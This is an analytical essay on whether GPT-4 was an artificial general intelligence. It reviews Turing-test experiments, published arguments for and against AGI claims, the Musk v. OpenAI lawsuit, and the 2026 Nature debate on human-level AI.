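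Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested GPT-4 on a simpler version of the Turing test, with one conversation partner at a time. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), members of the public chatted online with either a person or a model. With its best prompt, GPT-4 convinced them that it was human in 49.7 percent of games, while people did so in 66 percent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a more controlled experiment, in which the figures were 54 percent for GPT-4, 67 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

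Whether GPT-4 passed the Turing test depends on the standard. Judges did no better than chance at identifying it, but they rated real people as human more often than they did GPT-4. A two-person conversation is also easier for the machine, because the judge can't compare it directly with a person. In three-party tests by other researchers, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

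Jones and Bergen (2025) used the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and human witness. The judge had a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and five minutes to question both. A typical game had only eight messages. Some models received a prompt with detailed instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others received little more than the rules and an instruction to seem human.

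| Machine | Students chose it as the human | Online workers did | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges took GPT-4.5, a larger successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2025, for a human considerably more often than they did the actual humans. ELIZA's low score suggests that the judges were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 met Turing's 30 percent mark even without the persona.

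The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making it any more intelligent, which is a good reason not to use the test as a measure of general intelligence. The judges also rarely tested intelligence, making small talk in 61 percent of games and asking about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned style, such as a typo or a natural tone. One of the better clues that a witness was a person was not knowing something that any AI would know, so a modern model has to hide much of what it knows to pass.

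The 2025 test did not include the original GPT-4, so GPT-4.5's success doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have passed. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, but that doesn't settle the question either, because GPT-4o never received the persona prompt.

### The argument from generality

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further than the Microsoft researchers. They wrote that the models of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that in a few decades people would recognise them as its first true examples.

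Their argument starts from the difference between narrow and general systems. Deep Blue only played chess, and SYSTRAN, another early program, only translated. In their view, training one network on many tasks doesn't make it general, because engineers still choose the tasks. By this standard, Gato was narrow despite its 604 tasks. A language model is different because a user can describe a task that its designers never thought of. In one of their examples, a user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, then asks for some.

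Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count five kinds of generality. The models can discuss any topic that people have written about online. They can do many sorts of task, from summarising to customer support. Some can handle images, sound or robot controls as well as text. They can work in dozens of languages and translate between pairs for which they have seen no example translations. They can also follow new instructions, which both men consider especially important.

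They admit that the models invent citations and make simple arithmetic mistakes, but think the models are general anyway. They compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but it could repeat instructions and choose between them depending on a result, so engineers could program it for all kinds of calculation. Later computers improved on everything except this generality. They argue that requiring a model to have no flaws amounts to requiring superintelligence.

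The comparison is clever, but ENIAC was general in a more precise sense than GPT-4. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can run any calculation that a newer one can. GPT-4 has no such guarantee. More time would not have let it match o1, because it lacked the training that taught o1 to use long reasoning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that neural networks can in principle imitate any computer program, but the fact that someone could build a network to do this does not show that GPT-4 can.

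They also say that general intelligence should be measured with a scorecard rather than a yes or no, and that better measurements show it increasing gradually. This fits the evidence well but their title less well, because saying that AGI is "already here" requires an agreed threshold on that gradual scale.

Their better point is against critics who demand that an AGI work in a particular way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols. They argue that if a system passes a well-designed test, its inner workings are no reason to fail it, and anyone who disagrees should improve the test. They question evidence for their own view too. They doubt exam results because developers may tune models to the questions, and they say the models are not fully qualified to be doctors or lawyers. They also warn that people tend to mistake fluent language for intelligence, which would help a machine in a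 Turing test.

### Marcus and Davis's reply

Marcus and Davis replied within about a week that the essay had moved the goalposts. They had asked Legg, who is more optimistic than they are, and he agreed that it had lowered the standard for AGI. The objection bears on what should be called AGI, but it doesn't show that generality was the wrong thing to look for.

Marcus and Davis's strongest objection was to the claim that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, if it can be put into words and scored. They listed exceptions such as checking whether a claim is true, writing factual prose, and reading and understanding a whole book. Later measurements support them. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-4 did far worse than people at finding facts with a web browser, which is an information task with a clear score.

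They also rejected the idea that the most important parts of AGI already existed, arguing that nobody can know which parts matter most until someone has built one. They suspected that AGI would need reliable planning and a detailed model of the world that it kept up to date, and they thought the field was still a few major shifts in approach away. Later gains from reinforcement learning make Agüera y Arcas and Norvig look more right about this than they did at the time, but the models they were describing still lacked something important.

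Marcus and Davis also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on, which made its scores hard to interpret. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't check the claim that the models did tasks they had not trained for. GPT-4's partial success on the ConceptARC puzzles is better evidence on this point, because the puzzles were newer than the model.

Some of their other arguments are weaker. They noted that the web was built for sharing scientific papers and turned out to have many other uses without being an AGI. But people do the work on the web, whereas GPT-4 writes the summary or translation itself. They also argued that if the models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything, yet engineers still preferred other methods for robotics, planning and games. But the need for other tools doesn't rule out general intelligence, since people are generally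 intelligent and still use calculators.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Whether GPT-4 was an AGI had commercial consequences for OpenAI. Microsoft had invested in the company and licensed its technology, but the licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. If GPT-4 was an AGI, Microsoft had no right to build products on it.

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board in 2018, sued the company in February 2024. His complaint alleged that GPT-4 was an AGI algorithm and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and it asked the court to rule that this was the case. As evidence that GPT-4 was AGI, he cited its results on the bar exam and the GRE, and the *Sparks* paper, which was written by Microsoft researchers. He argued that OpenAI had promised to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity but was keeping GPT-4 secret for Microsoft's profit. He also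 argued that OpenAI's new board would never declare that it had reached AGI, because Microsoft had too much influence over it.

The complaint described AGI as a machine with human-like intelligence for a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI's charter is much stricter, requiring a system to outperform people at most paid work. OpenAI told its staff that GPT-4 was not an AGI because it could do only small tasks within many jobs, while people still did nearly all the work. That was a reasonable reading of the charter, but OpenAI had as strong a motive to deny that GPT-4 was AGI as Musk had to claim it was. Musk had also founded a competitor, xAI, and less than two years earlier he had expected AGI by 2029.

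Musk withdrew the complaint in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the case ended without a decision on whether GPT-4 was an AGI. A ruling would have settled what the contract meant by AGI, a narrower question than what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI and Microsoft had already changed the procedure for declaring AGI in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any such declaration by OpenAI.

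### The claim returns in 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the case again in *Nature*, with much stronger models as evidence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing tests) is a linguist and computer scientist. All four were at the University of California, San Diego.

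Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that an AGI doesn't have to be perfect or know everything, since no person meets those standards. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass all humans. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do because we can't look inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

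The university's account, by Erika Johnson, describes three levels of evidence. At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctorate-level problems in several fields, and is competent at creative and practical work. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that few people would reach the third.

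They spend much of their article answering objections, usually by pointing to someone intelligent with the same limitation. They argue that intelligence doesn't need a working body, because Stephen Hawking could barely move. In their view, a system that invents facts can still be intelligent, because people also have false memories and state them confidently. They say the same of a system that learns slowly, since a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. To argue that a system can be intelligent even if it acts only when asked, they imagine the oracle at Delphi as always giving correct answers.

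Not all the philosophers who discussed the article in the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were persuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, some of which involve controlling a body, yet the article calls it biased to require a body. Tim Maudlin returned to the giant lookup table, which could give all the right answers without any intelligence. He thinks behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know they are people. He argued that a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if you know someone has been making convincing imitations.

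Maudlin is right that what we should infer from a system's behaviour depends partly on the system's origins. A good exam answer, for example, is weaker evidence of intelligence if the model has trained on millions of exam answers. But this is a reason to use new and varied tests, and a system that keeps passing them becomes harder to dismiss as an imitation. The lookup table, which nobody could build, shows only that a system could in principle pass such tests without being intelligent.

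### Two replies in *Nature*

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of the reply they had sent to the journal. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse good test results with real-world flexibility. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and the judges' gullibility. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, which seems small for a technology as capable as a person. However, companies can be slow to adopt a capable system, so the estimate is weak evidence about what the system can do.

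Their deeper objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the birds succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly. In another study, language models' ratings of which news sources were reliable often matched people's. People became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models' confidence stayed high.

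The study of news sources is better evidence than the pigeons, because confidence that ignores the evidence will eventually lead to mistakes. Its results may reflect how companies train assistants as much as they reflect prediction itself. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence in multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right until assistant training made the match much worse.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard, but it doesn't support their objection to judging by behaviour, because its formula scores only results, however an agent achieves them. The definition does support their demand for success in unfamiliar situations, but that demand concerns which behaviour to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismiss AI solutions to open problems as mostly fast recombination of known techniques, a view that has become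 harder to maintain since OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), of the University of Florence, argues in *Human mind and LLMs only one is a black box* that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. He says we can explain a language model's output by the known process that generates its text. He accepts that AGI is possible, but thinks that proving it would require behaviour that this process can't fully explain. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian essay about his letter, he calls the symmetry between the two cases fictitious.

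No machine could count as intelligent under Vannacci's rule, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person does by the activity of neurons, the rule would also give us a reason to stop calling people intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens is also different from knowing how it does so. Researchers had to look inside Othello-GPT to find that it keeps track of the board. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's account that researchers built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

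### Does the 2026 argument cover GPT-4?

Chen and colleagues wrote about the models of early 2026, and much of their evidence would not apply to GPT-4. GPT-4 did at least roughly reach the first of their levels. It could hold a conversation about almost anything, and in five-minute chats people judged it to be human about half the time.

GPT-4 did not reach the expert level. It did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, an early step in selecting the American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its biology result was outstanding, but Chen and colleagues ask for expert problem solving in several fields. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on the exam by Hendrycks and colleagues.

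They could answer that we don't ask people to perform at an expert level. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that we credit individuals with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". We do, but we also know a lot about people before we test them. Someone who chats easily about history can almost certainly also learn a new card game, remember the conversation tomorrow and notice when a plan has failed. None of this followed from a good conversation with GPT-4, so the conversation was much weaker evidence of general ability.

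Their answers to objections have a similar problem. Hawking's case shows that a general intelligence can lack movement, and that of Henry Molaison, who could not form new memories, shows that it can lack lasting memory. Other people invent facts, learn slowly or plan badly. Each comparison is reasonable by itself, but GPT-4 had all of these limitations at once, which no person does. By their own definition, an AGI can do almost all human cognitive tasks, so the number of exceptions matters even if no single one is decisive.

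One can still argue, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did, that GPT-4 had modest general intelligence. That claim has to rest on the evidence available in 2023. The later medals and proofs suggest that GPT-4 was an early step towards much more capable systems, but the models that achieved them had training that GPT-4 did not.
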